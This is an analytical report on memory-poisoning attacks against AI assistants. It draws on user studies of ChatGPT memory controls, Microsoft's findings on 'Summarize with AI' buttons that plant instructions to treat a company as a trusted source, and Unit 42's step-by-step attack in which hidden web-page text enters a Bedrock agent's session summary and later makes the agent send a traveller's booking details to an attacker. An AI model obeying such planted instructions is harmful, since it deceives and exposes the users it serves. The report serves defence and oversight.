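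Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed a larger group, 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a month. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, so the survey should not have attracted unusually worried people. On average, participants had engaged in 1.4 of the eight protective behaviours listed. None of the eight concerned stored memories, so this evidence is indirect. The survey does show that people can know about a control without using it, since 28.9% knew that they could stop a company from training models on their chats but only 7.1% had done so.

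The most common protective behaviour in the survey was deleting chat history, at 31.3%. This would do little against a planted entry, because a memory that ChatGPT saved during a chat can remain after that chat is deleted.

### What people do when they want something gone

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) watched 15 people try to manage a chatbot's memory. All of them used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant not to retain something. Each participant used a prototype chatbot that already held 12 saved memories and eight past conversations, and sent it a sensitive message based on an invented scenario. The researchers then asked participants to assume they didn't want the chatbot to keep the information.

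Only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 had experienced a similar problem before, and the researchers had just given them a reason to act, so a user with no suspicion would presumably be less likely to reach the page. However, the participants were using an unfamiliar interface by remotely controlling a researcher's screen. Three in 15 shouldn't be read as a rate for ChatGPT.

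Asking the chatbot to forget something is also reasonable, and OpenAI offers it as a way to remove a saved memory. But the victim of a planted entry doesn't know what to ask it to forget. She could instead ask what ChatGPT remembers about her, as OpenAI's help page also suggests, but the model writes the answer, and its prompt may contain the planted entry. The list of saved memories doesn't depend on the model's answer in the same way. One of Xu and colleagues' participants proposed doing both, first questioning the chatbot and then checking the memory page if still in doubt.

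Users also disagree about what deletion achieves. In the UK survey, 36% wrongly thought that opting out of training would remove what a model had already learned from their data. Others trust the controls too little. One participant in *What should AI forget?* deleted the memories and the conversation to "cover my bases" but was still unsure whether the chatbot could use the information. A participant in the 2025 interviews doubted that a memory deleted on screen would disappear from the company's database. Xu and colleagues separately surveyed 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something. Some had done nothing because they didn't know what would work, and others complained of having to search long memory lists, unlike the short ones in Garimella's collection.

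Some users manage their saved memories carefully. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users describe deliberately storing instructions, workflows and frameworks for writing in ChatGPT's memory so that they can call them up with a short prompt. Someone who uses saved memories this way would have a fair chance of noticing one they hadn't added. However, people who argue about memory on a forum are unlikely to be typical.

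None of these researchers logged how often people open or delete memories in their own accounts, and OpenAI gives no figure in its announcement of the new memory system or on its help page. The claim that users rarely look rests on small samples and self-reports. Most of the evidence still supports it, and I would be surprised if a log of real accounts contradicted it.

### What a "Memory updated" notice can achieve

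A notice in the chat tells the user about a new memory without her having to open the settings page. It appears when the memory is written, so she could still connect a planted entry with the document she has just opened. But notices also appear often for legitimate memories. The 2,050 memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* came from conversations with 22,971 user messages, or about one memory for every 11 messages. If ChatGPT displayed a notice each time, the average user with memories saw about 32 of them, nearly all harmless. A user who clicked on the first few and found notes about her diet and her job could reasonably have stopped checking.

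The interviews provide little evidence on whether people noticed when their assistants stored memories. *Ghost of the past* reports that 30 of the 40 interviewees were unaware of a notification when ChatGPT added a memory, but the wording doesn't make clear whether they overlooked one or never received one. In the 2025 interviews, one participant complained that the system shows users which memory it has updated but not which memories it has used. That participant had never opened the management interface, so they had seen update notices but not the list of stored memories.

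Studies of privacy notices offer a rough comparison. Zhang and colleagues summarise several of them in *Ghost of the past*. In 2002, 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy, and the figure rose to only 1% after a public controversy. None of the 120 participants who tried an invented search engine opened its policy. In a simulated social network, 26% of people viewed the policies when they joined. In a survey, 20.3% of participants clicked to see privacy information.

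Memory notices should get more clicks than links to privacy policies, because they lead to a line or two about the user rather than pages of legal text. Even so, in each of those cases at least about three quarters of people ignored an optional link. If users clicked memory notices at the survey's rate of 20.3%, about four out of five planted entries would go unread when the notice appeared, and users who did click would still have to recognise that the entry was planted.

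Users pay more attention to privacy controls that are harder to miss. Zhang and colleagues built MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on that appears beside the chat after each message. It lists private facts that a model could infer from the user's messages and memories, marks the most sensitive in red, and shows the text behind each inference when clicked. In a five-day study with 36 people, participants spent an average of 30 seconds managing their privacy with the add-on and 24 seconds with a copy of ChatGPT's memory controls. Afterwards, GPT-4o could infer significantly less private information from the messages and memories of the people using the add-on.

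Five days is too short to learn whether people would start ignoring MemoAnalyzer, and the participants were paid to take part in a study of privacy controls. Another limitation is that the add-on looks for private information, which a planted instruction may not contain.

Xu and colleagues tried to remove the need for users to check. Their system, FENCE, lets users choose from 15 categories of sensitive information, such as health or finances, and keeps conversations that touch on the chosen categories out of memory. It explains what it has done in a banner above the message box. Twelve of the 15 participants found its memory behaviour easier to understand than that of ordinary controls. One participant, after seeing the banner work as expected, felt "there's no point in me following up further".

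That reassurance is the intended result for private information, but it could do harm in the case of memory poisoning. A preference for a brand of meal kit falls into none of the 15 categories, so FENCE would presumably let it into memory from an ordinary chat. A user who trusts the banner might be less inclined to check the list.

Some of the 2025 interviewees wanted to approve memories before ChatGPT saved or changed them, much as Rehberger had recommended. Users can overlook a notice but not a request for approval. But if ChatGPT kept saving memories at the rate in Dash, Das and colleagues' sample, it would interrupt users for approval about once every 11 messages in the chats where it writes memories. A developer could make the requests bearable by having the assistant save much less, or ask only when the conversation includes outside content such as a web page or file.

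### From a list to a summary

Most of this evidence concerns the list of saved memories, which was the whole of ChatGPT's memory in 2024 but is no longer the only thing users see. OpenAI added synthesised memory alongside the list in April 2025. The version it began releasing in June 2026, which users review through a summary page, can work without the list.

A user who opened the list could read the notes that ChatGPT would load into her next chat. The summary is only what OpenAI calls a "high-level view" and may omit details, so a planted entry could influence answers without appearing in it. None of the studies described here tested whether that happens, but a user who reads the whole summary and finds nothing wrong can no longer conclude that nothing was planted.

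ChatGPT keeps revising its synthesised memory, so a user who checks the summary page again after a month should also expect different wording. A new line on the old list recorded a particular write to memory, but a new sentence on the summary page may be text planted by an attacker, an inference from recent chats or a rewording of something old.

Deleting the remembered information in the summary and turning memory off may not permanently remove an injected memory either, because the user's past chats remain. If she turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from them. If an attacker's text in an old chat can enter synthesised memory at all, it could then do so again.

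The new design makes inspection easier in other respects. When ChatGPT uses personal context in an answer, it may display a list of sources under the response, and the user can open the past chat, file or email that contributed. The 2024 list had no such feature. OpenAI wrote in its original announcement that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so a user who found a strange note had no obvious way to trace it. Now, a user who gets an odd product recommendation might open the sources and trace it to an email from a stranger.

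The source list also appears when a memory is having an effect, which gives the user a reason to look, and she has only a few items to check instead of everything ChatGPT has stored. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response, so it is more useful for confirming a suspicion, such as when a suspicious email appears among the sources, than for ruling one out.

More users might also read the summary than read the list. It is a single overview in ordinary prose, and users can correct it by typing into a text field. OpenAI has not published evidence on whether people read it. The company evaluated the new system on how well it carries context forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Its announcement reports no test of whether users can find a mistake. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* recommends leaving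 the feature on but occasionally opening the summary to read it properly, because "convenience and visibility are pulling against each other".

Users who can switch back to the itemised list can, on some plans and platforms, also search it, sort it and see its version history. This is probably the best view of saved memories ChatGPT has offered for finding a planted entry. The people most likely to choose it are those who already looked after their lists, such as the forum users who objected to the summary. Someone who never opened the old panel is unlikely to restore it in the settings.

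### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini give users broadly similar controls to ChatGPT's. According to Xu and colleagues, users of all three assistants can turn memory off for the whole account, or inspect and remove what the assistant has kept through memory settings, chat history or activity pages. They can also hold a conversation that doesn't feed into memory, called Temporary Chat in ChatGPT and Gemini and Incognito Chat in Claude. Gemini also displayed a notice when Rehberger's attack wrote to its memory.

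A user who turns memory off loses all the personalisation she wanted. She has to choose a temporary or incognito chat before the conversation starts, which is too early if she learns only later that a document was malicious. The remaining option is the settings pages, which again depend on the user deciding to look. Whether Claude or Gemini users look more often is an open question, because the interviews on memory dealt mainly with ChatGPT and Xu and colleagues' participants used a prototype.

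## Memory instructions hidden in “Summarize with AI” buttons

Rehberger, Tenable, LayerX and Radware all published demonstrations of memory injection. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that ordinary businesses were trying to write to the memories of their website readers' AI assistants. The businesses put buttons on their sites that offered an AI summary of an article. Clicking the button sent the reader's assistant a prompt that asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

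### What a click does

Most major assistants let anyone build a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in. Suppose the vegetarian user clicks "Summarize with AI" under a curry recipe on a blog. The link opens her own assistant, where she is already logged in, and runs a prompt that the blog's owner wrote. She gets her summary, but if the assistant also obeys the rest of the prompt, it saves a memory entry that favours the blog, and that entry can influence its answer the next time she asks about dinner.

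Microsoft's researchers tried this with an invented website called ProductivityHub, and The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reproduces their screenshots. When the cursor is over the button, the browser displays the full address, including the prompt. After the click, the prompt appears in the assistant's input field, but the assistant has already started answering. The memory page then has an entry under "Interests", dated 29 January 2026, which records that the user had a ProductivityHub article summarized and treated the site as a preferred source of productivity advice.

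So at least one assistant would store such an entry. The entry presents the site's instruction as the user's own preference, although the mention of the summary gives a careful reader a clue to its source.

Users have more chances to notice this attack than to notice SpAIware, because the prompt is visible to anyone who looks at the right moment. But the prompt arrives as the user's own message, not in a page or file that the assistant reads. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, points out that clicking one of these buttons therefore bypasses defences aimed at outside content.

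The chat history could mislead a later reviewer for the same reason. For example, Dash, Das and colleagues searched donated ChatGPT histories by keyword, and their search would have counted a button's prompt as a genuine user request.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes, and traced them to 31 companies. Their post reports "over 50" prompts and 14 industries in its opening, but 50 prompts and "more than a dozen" industries where it describes the method.

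The number of companies is 31, as in Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, but some secondary reports give it as 50, which is the number of prompts. For example, the AI-generated summary in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, refers to "over 50 companies".

The companies included financial, health and legal services, software firms, marketing agencies, recipe sites and one security vendor. Microsoft says all were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Most of the published examples were instructions to remember a site as a trusted or authoritative source on some topic. The most aggressive prompts contained full marketing copy for the assistant to remember, including a product's features. A user who opened her memory list would probably recognise a sales pitch, but she might mistake a short note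 about a preferred website for her own.

Microsoft took its 60-day count from email, but it found these links mainly behind buttons on websites and only "in some cases" in emails. The count would miss a company that used the buttons only on its own pages, unless someone happened to email the link, so the real number of companies is probably well above 31. Pkg Stats' *citemet* reproduces the documentation of a free software package that generates the links. The documentation recommends adding them to newsletters, which may be how many of them reached Microsoft's sample.

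Microsoft doesn't say how many links or emails its researchers reviewed, so nobody can calculate what share of such links contained a memory instruction. The post's judgement that the technique is "already widespread" is therefore based on the variety of companies and prompts.

### What the count leaves out

A company's link has to get through several more stages before it does what the company wants. Microsoft has figures for the first stage only:

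| Stage | Evidence in Microsoft's post |
|---|---|
| A company puts a memory instruction in a link | 50 prompts from 31 companies |
| A reader clicks the link | No figure |
| The assistant saves an entry | One demonstration with an invented website |
| The entry changes a later answer | Hypothetical examples |
| The user opens her memory settings and finds the entry | No figure |
| Time between the write and its discovery | No figure |

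Fifty prompts could have produced thousands of planted memory entries or very few, because a prompt is counted once whether it appears in one email or in a newsletter with a million subscribers.

Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* reports that the food blog Leite's Culinaria, which added AI buttons in June 2025, recorded 745 clicks on the option to summarize a recipe, compared with 5,416 on ingredient substitutions and 1,640 on scaling a recipe. The article doesn't say whether the blog's prompts asked the assistant to remember anything. If the prompts behind all 745 summary clicks had done so and one in ten had worked, they would have planted about 75 memory entries. The one-in-ten rate is made up, and the real rate could be zero if the assistant ignored such requests.

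The harms in Microsoft's post are also hypothetical. In one example, a button stores an instruction in a finance chief's AI assistant to recommend a particular supplier, and weeks later he follows that recommendation and signs a contract worth millions. In another, a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on the advice of a poisoned assistant. Both are plausible, but the researchers don't report any real user receiving a biased recommendation.

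### Before and after February 2026

The age of the tools shows roughly how long companies had been doing this before Microsoft reported it. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) introduced the method on 29 June 2025 as CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". Yesilyurt, a marketer, offered a free link generator, a WordPress plugin and sample links for five AI services. His generator, *AI Share Button URL Creator*, is advertised as a way to build a brand's "presence in AI memory". Microsoft named it in an early version of its post as one of the tools behind the trend.

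Microsoft's post came about seven and a half months after 29 June. The practice may be a little older, since Yesilyurt says he had already tried the buttons on his 20 busiest pages and then on his whole site. His page now links to articles about 2026, so he has edited it since, and the generator and the plugin may be newer than the date at the top.

The citemet package's release date is less certain. LLMrefs, the company that maintains the package, dates its article on the method to 10 November 2025 in its article list, *Open Source*. The package was available by 28 November, when *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* (Berry, 2025) explained how to install it. That was about two and a half months before Microsoft's post.

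The practice was seven and a half months old when Microsoft published. An entry saved on the first day and never deleted would have been just as old, but nobody has shown that one existed. Yesilyurt suggested that online shops run a campaign before Black Friday so that customers' assistants would already remember the brand when the sales began. His plan depends on entries lasting for weeks, but he offers no measurement of how long they last.

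Microsoft's disclosure didn't end the practice. Sometime after February, Reflectiz examined live websites and found a seller of consent-management software whose summary buttons also contained an instruction for the assistant to tag the site as a source of expertise. A web security vendor had put "ask AI" buttons on pages that compared it with its competitors. Its button for the assistant Grok sent a prompt for a summary based only on the vendor's own page, so a buyer who wanted a second opinion would have got only the vendor's view. The prompt also included an instruction to save the vendor's site as a trusted source.

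Reflectiz gives no count of such sites and doesn't report checking anyone's stored memories. It claims that the effect of a click "lasts indefinitely", which is true if the assistant saves an entry and nobody deletes it, but it didn't test how often that happens. *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, June 2026) still warned buyers about hidden instructions that influence which vendors their assistants pick. Nobody appears to have repeated Microsoft's count or measured how many of these instructions end up in memory.

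### Results that varied by assistant

The links Microsoft found targeted several assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The researchers write that the attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that the results changed as developers altered their memory features and protections. They don't rank the assistants or give an injection success rate (the share of attempts in which the planted entry is stored) for any of them. Their findings therefore don't support the claim in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) that the technique "worked against" all of them.

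In multiple cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. They mention this straight after describing Copilot's protections, so it may apply only to Microsoft's own assistant. This is good news for anyone who clicks such a button now, but as with OpenAI's fix for SpAIware, there is no mention of cleaning up existing memories.

The toolmakers' evidence is mostly about traffic. Yesilyurt published screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but a summary can send a reader back to the article even if the assistant saved no memory. He also conceded that people on ChatGPT's free tier might not get a summary from a link alone, and Berry writes that the ChatGPT links work best for paying subscribers. Both comments are about whether the assistant can read the page, not whether it will save a memory.

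Berry's description also doesn't clearly distinguish conversation history from saved memories. He says the assistant reads the page and stores it "in the conversation history", and that later answers may mention the brand "from memory". A chat in the history is not an item on the list of saved memories, though synthesised memory might draw on it.

### The case for the buttons

Toolmakers and site owners present the buttons as a convenience. Berry argues that they have "genuine utility" because they give the reader a useful summary or analysis. He warns site owners against manipulative prompts, such as those telling an assistant to ignore its previous instructions. The package's documentation nevertheless advises site owners to explicitly ask the assistant to "remember" their brand. Another button tool, AInauten's *AI Summary Widget*, has a preset called "Cite & Remember".

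The fullest defence of the buttons is a Search Engine Land article by Casey Markee, a consultant who works with food and lifestyle bloggers. He agrees that invisible instructions on a web page are deceptive, but argues that most buttons are different because the user chooses to click, can see the prompt, and can edit or ignore it. The memory affects one person's assistant and doesn't retrain the model or change anyone's search rankings. He compares the buttons to bookmarks.

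This is a fair description of a button labelled "Remember this site", one of the labels Markee lists, but less fair for a button that mentions only a summary. Markee recommends prompting the assistant both to give a summary and to associate the blog with expertise in its subject. A reader who clicks for a summary has not agreed to that association.

His claim that users can edit the prompt conflicts with Microsoft and Reflectiz, who describe prompts that run as soon as the page opens. Assistants may differ in whether they run the prompt immediately, but if they do, users see it too late to change it.

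Unlike a bookmark, a saved memory can also affect answers to questions the user asks months later, even if the user never opens it. Markee calls this memory "user-controlled", but users can only control entries they know about, and the interviews with ChatGPT users suggest that few people open their list of saved memories.

Reflectiz classes a leading question about a company's product as aggressive marketing, because the question affects a single answer. It classes an instruction that changes later answers without the user's knowledge as memory poisoning. Reflectiz also reports that most of the prefilled links it saw were benign, so counting sites with AI buttons would greatly overstate how many try to write to memory.

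### Finding the links without opening a memory

Microsoft's researchers found all of this by reading links. They didn't need access to anyone's assistant, because the instruction is part of the link's address. Their post gives other security teams three sample searches to run in Microsoft's Defender software, none of which searches stored memories. The first looks through email for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". The second does the same for messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and the third lists the users who clicked.

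Links are a sensible place to look for these instructions because one analyst can search a whole company's email at once, whereas each memory list belongs to a separate user. The link also contains the site owner's original instruction, before an assistant turns it into something that reads like the user's own preference.

A search of links can't establish what is in memory. Microsoft says only that a match means users "may have clicked" and "could have compromised AI memories". An innocent prompt that asks an assistant to cite its sources would also match. The email and Teams searches would miss buttons clicked on web pages, where Microsoft mostly saw the practice. For those clicks, the post suggests similar searches of other records, such as browser history.

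The sample searches also reach back no more than 30 days. If an employee clicked a button in October and her company ran the searches in February, the results would not show the click, even though the entry could still be in her account.

Readable text helped defenders discover the campaign, but they read it on its way to the assistant, without anyone reading a victim's memory. Their success is therefore not evidence that people inspect what an assistant has stored. Some users may have opened their memory lists and deleted an entry about a company they had never mentioned, but Microsoft's method could not have detected them.

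Removing an entry still requires someone to open the memory store. Microsoft advises users to delete any memories they "don't remember creating". ChatGPT writes most memories unasked, so a user who followed this advice strictly would delete nearly everything. Users could instead look for entries that favour a particular company or website, though some of those will be genuine. A screenshot of Copilot's memory page in The Decoder's article shows two sample entries, a preference about punctuation and "User thinks Microsoft is the best company". A reviewer could not tell from the wording of the second entry whether the user had typed it or a link had inserted it.

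## Amazon Bedrock Agents: planted session summaries and what operators monitor

Checking session summaries falls mainly to the company that runs the agent, since its customers often have no page where they can view the agent's memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on 9 October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on such summaries. The researchers built a chatbot with Amazon Bedrock Agents, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building and running AI agents, and used a web page to plant an instruction in the agent's stored summary of a chat.

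### From the web page to the next booking

The chatbot was a travel assistant that could book, look up and cancel trips and read web pages. When a chat ends, Bedrock Agents can have a language model write a session summary from the transcript. A chat ends when the operator's software closes it or the user has been idle for long enough, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*. The service stores the summary under an ID for that user and loads it into the user's next chat.

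The transcript also includes the text of any web page the agent has fetched. Someone who controls a page can therefore put text in front of the model that writes the summary. Unit 42's attack worked like this:

1. The attacker publishes a guide to five American national parks and their nearest airports. The page also contains instructions that a browser doesn't display.
2. The attacker persuades a traveller to give the page's address to the chatbot.
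3. The agent fetches the page and answers her question from the visible guide.
4. The chat ends. The model summarises what she wanted and what the agent did, and includes the attacker's instructions in the summary.
5. Several days later, she starts a new chat to book a flight. The service loads the summary into the agent's prompt as part of its standing instructions.
6. The agent books the flight. It also adds her booking details to a web address on the attacker's server and requests that address, using its tool for reading web pages.

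The researchers wrote the hidden text for the summarising model and formatted it to look like that model's own instructions. The text was unrelated to the traveller's question, so the agent left it out of its answer in the first chat.

AWS's default summary directions may have helped the attack. They require at least two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but allow more. They also require the model never to forget any detail of the conversation. In Unit 42's test, the attacker's instructions became an additional topic with a label such as "validation goal", and the service stores every topic in the summary.

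### What the traveller saw

In the first chat, the traveller saw a list of parks with flight times from Washington, DC. In the second, she saw a confirmation of her flight to Kalispell, Montana. Both answers were correct, and neither chat showed any sign that the agent had been tampered with.

The victim of this attack had less chance of noticing it than Rehberger's victims did in the SpAIware and Gemini attacks, where the assistant displayed a notice when it saved a memory. Bedrock Agents writes the summary after the chat has ended, so there is no reply to attach a notice to. An operator could show users a notice at the start of their next chat, but would have to build that feature.

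Asking the chatbot might not have revealed the planted summary either. AWS's default prompt for running the agent includes a direction to refuse questions about its instructions, tools or prompt, and the stored summary is part of that prompt. The agent might still have answered, but Unit 42 doesn't report asking it what it remembered.

### The settings Unit 42 used

The agent ran on Nova Premier v1, an Amazon model. Unit 42 turned memory on, kept AWS's default prompts for running the agent and writing summaries, and left Bedrock Guardrails off, which filters text going into and out of a model. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the traveller who submitted the page.

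Unit 42 calls this a "minimally protected configuration". The operator has to turn on memory, which is off by default, and give the agent a way to read web pages. The agent has no guardrail, and doesn't run the check AWS provides for user input, unless the operator also sets these up. Someone who builds a travel assistant with memory and web access but does nothing more about security would therefore have roughly the agent that Unit 42 attacked.

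The post shows that a web page can plant an instruction in a session summary and that the instruction can take effect in a later chat. It doesn't report an injection success rate or the number of attempts, and it covers only one model. Another model might have left the instruction out of the summary or ignored it in the later chat.

### What the operator could have read

An operator of this chatbot could have found evidence of the attack in several places, though AWS's default settings would have kept only one of them:

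| Record | What it could show of this attack | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Session summary | The planted instruction | Kept for 30 days by default once memory is on |
| Trace | The instruction in a later prompt, and the request to the attacker's server | Returned only if the operator enables it |
| Model invocation log | Full prompts and responses, with the time of each | Off by default |
| Summarisation log | Probably nothing, since it covers failures | The operator must set up delivery |

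The summary is the most direct evidence. According to AWS's *View memory sessions*, operators can open summaries in the web console or request them with a program, and a new one can take several minutes to appear. Anyone who knew that summaries normally have two topics would have a good chance of noticing a third containing an unfamiliar web address. But the third topic's label could mislead a hurried reader, because "validation" sounds like a routine that another developer might have added.

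AWS's default directions are to include all details of the agent's actions in the summary. Unit 42's screenshot of the later prompt shows that the summary recorded the agent reading a web page and included the page's address. An operator who read the summary could have identified the malicious page from it, which was not possible with ChatGPT's list of saved memories in 2024.

But someone has to open the right summary to find a planted entry. Programs request summaries through AWS's *GetAgentMemory* operation, and each request must name a single memory ID, which normally means a single user. A program can easily collect the summaries by working through a list of IDs, but reading them takes much longer. Suppose a travel company has 10,000 users with five summaries each, and an employee spends 30 seconds on each summary. Reading them all would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working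 weeks. If the company instead checks 100 users at random and the attacker has reached only one user, it has a 1% chance of finding the planted entry. A company might therefore want a program to screen the summaries first.

Regularly reading the summaries also reduces users' privacy. The summaries contain what people asked for and what the agent did for them, so an employee who checks them for attacks also reads customers' travel plans. A company might reasonably limit who can read them, which would leave fewer people able to spot a planted entry.

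### Traces and logs

A trace is a step-by-step record of how an agent reached a response. AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* explains that it contains the prompt at each step, the agent's reasoning, and what the agent sent to its tools and got back. In the second chat, a trace would have shown the planted instruction, the agent's plan to follow it, and the request to the attacker's server.

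A trace would probably not have shown the agent storing the instruction. AWS's list of the steps that a trace can cover includes checking the user's input, running the agent and applying a guardrail, but not writing the summary. The trace of the first chat would still have included the text of the malicious page, because the tool returned it. AWS returns traces with the agent's responses, so the operator's software presumably has to save them for anyone to read them later.

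Model invocation logs are better suited to an investigation. They record the full text sent to and returned by a model, with the time, so an operator could work out when an instruction entered the memory and which later chats it affected. However, AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this logging is off by default, and the operator must set up storage for the logs before turning it on. An operator who turned it on after becoming suspicious would have no record of the first chat.

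Unit 42 describes these logs as a record of every prompt and response, but AWS lists only four types of request that they can cover, and the request that starts a Bedrock agent isn't one of them. The agent's calls to its model may still appear, but an operator who relies on the logs can first run a test chat to check that they include the summarising step.

Bedrock can also send operators a log about summarisation, once they set up delivery as described in AWS's *Enable memory summarization log delivery*. AWS says this log covers failures caused by an operator's own changes to the summarising prompt or to the code that processes its output. In Unit 42's attack, the operator had made no such changes and the summarisation worked, so there was no failure of this kind to log.

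### How long a summary lasts

Bedrock Agents keeps a session summary for 30 days unless the operator sets a different period between 1 and 365 days, according to AWS's *Enable agent memory*. The operator can also limit how many recent sessions the agent remembers, and AWS's example uses five. An instruction planted in a summary can therefore disappear without anyone finding it, unlike one planted in a ChatGPT saved memory.

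The harm the instruction does in the meantime depends on how often the victim uses the chatbot. Suppose she books a trip every three months. With the 30-day default, the planted summary will expire before she returns, and the attacker will get nothing. If the operator has chosen 365 days, it will last through her next four bookings. If she uses the chatbot every day and it stores only five sessions, the planted summary should drop out within a week, though by then the attacker will have received details from several chats.

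The instruction might outlast the summary that first contained it. AWS's default summarising prompt includes the user's earlier summaries along with the new conversation. If the model copied the attacker's instruction into the next summary, the copy would have its own 30-day retention period, and this could happen again after each chat. Unit 42 doesn't report testing this. Even if the model didn't copy the instruction, the next summary would probably list the agent's request to the attacker's server, because the prompt calls for the details of each action. That would give the operator another chance to notice the attack.

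Automatic deletion limits the damage but also removes evidence. Once the summary has expired, an operator can learn what it contained only from logs or saved traces. If logging was on at the time, the invocation logs could outlast the summary by months, because AWS keeps them until the operator deletes the logging configuration.

An operator who finds a planted summary can remove the instruction by deleting all of that user's stored sessions, which also deletes the genuine summaries. The attacker's page is unaffected and could replant the instruction if the traveller asked about the page again.

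### Amazon's reply

Unit 42 went over its research with Amazon before publishing. Amazon's representatives welcomed the work but considered the problem easy to mitigate with existing Bedrock features. In particular, they said Bedrock Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that the attack was not a vulnerability in Bedrock itself and attributed it to the wider, unsolved problem of prompt injection.

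The post repeats Amazon's view that a guardrail and the default pre-processing prompt can stop this attack, but it doesn't include a test with either of them on. In another Unit 42 study, researchers got groups of cooperating Bedrock agents to reveal their instructions and run tools with inputs the attacker had chosen. The guardrail against prompt attacks stopped these attacks when it was on. That result is encouraging, but the attacks didn't target the summarising step, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail would have kept the instruction out of the traveller's summary.

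The pre-processing prompt looks less promising. It has a model judge whether the user's input is safe before the agent acts on it. The traveller's input was an ordinary request to read a travel guide, and the harmful text arrived only after the agent fetched the page. The check might have flagged an unknown web address, but neither Amazon nor Unit 42 explains how it would have caught this attack.

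The guardrail has a better chance, though AWS's descriptions don't make clear exactly what it covers. *Implement safeguards for your application by associating a guardrail with your agent* mentions user messages and model responses, but not fetched web pages or the writing of summaries. A post on AWS's security blog, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, covers agents built with a different toolkit. It warns that text from outside sources can influence an agent before a guardrail on the model can check it, and recommends checking what each tool returns, especially a tool that fetches web pages. It also says that the guardrail checks the prompt every time the agent calls the model. A fetched page should be in the prompt by the time the model works on it, so the guardrail may well have caught the hidden text in Unit 42's attack.

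In *Prompt injection security*, AWS takes responsibility for Bedrock's infrastructure and makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in what they build. It compares this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes a command to a database. The database provider supplies a secure product, and the developer has to write code that handles the text safely. The comparison is fair as a division of responsibility, but developers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, whereas Unit 42 writes that nobody has a complete solution for prompt injection.

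For agents, AWS recommends a guardrail, the pre-processing prompt, and a system prompt that clearly defines what the agent may do. Unit 42 also recommends filtering web content, limiting which sites an agent can visit, and logging and monitoring the agent's behaviour. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for several of these jobs, so operators may not need all of them. Limiting the agent to a few approved travel sites would have stopped this attack with little drawback.

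Neither list includes a regular review of stored summaries. Both companies focus on keeping the instruction out and noticing what the agent does afterwards, although the operator could open the store and read the planted text at any time.

### Keeping a log and reading it

An AWS guide by Bhatnagar, *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, calls invocation logging a best practice. But neither AWS's documentation nor Unit 42's post gives the number of operators who follow that advice, have traces turned on, or have ever opened a stored summary. We can't infer those numbers from the default settings, because a bank with a security team may log everything while a small travel company may never open the logging page.

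Even a reliable figure for how many operators log prompts would be weak evidence of how many inspect stored memory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 operators log every prompt, 20 of those 80 have someone who reads the logs even when nobody has complained, and five of those 20 also read stored summaries. If operators were asked "Do you log your agents' activity?", 80% would say yes, but only 5% would be inspecting memory. To support a claim that operators check memory, survey questions have to mention it by name and cover how recently someone read it. Companies that sell monitoring tools would also have a commercial reason to make the gap between logging and inspection look large.

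Keeping logs and reading new summaries are useful at different times. A log that nobody reads can't shorten an attack, but it can help an operator reconstruct one after a customer complains. Someone who reads new summaries every week might catch a planted instruction before the traveller's next booking, even without a log.

Amazon's newer service makes memory easier to monitor. The service that Unit 42 tested, now called Agents Classic, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS points new ones to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Classmethod's *[Update] I tried delivering Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory long-term memory events*, a post on a developer blog, explains that AgentCore can send the operator an event whenever a long-term memory record is created, changed or deleted. The operator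 can choose whether events include the record's full text or only details such as its ID and time.

If the events included the full text, an operator would have a dated copy of each new memory and a reason to look at it when it arrived. If they included only IDs and times, the operator would have to open the memory to see what had changed. Either way, a busy chatbot would produce a constant stream of mostly harmless events, much like ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notices, and the operator would need a person or a program to review them.

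AgentCore's monitoring features also cover requests to list or retrieve memory records, according to AWS. Records of those requests could provide better evidence about operators' habits than a survey, which would depend on people remembering how often they had checked. But agents also retrieve memories while working, so a researcher would have to separate their requests from those made by people. Operators also have to add code to their agents before AgentCore produces its memory logs, so the companies least attentive to memory would probably be missing from the data.

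## Agents that keep their memory and instructions in text files

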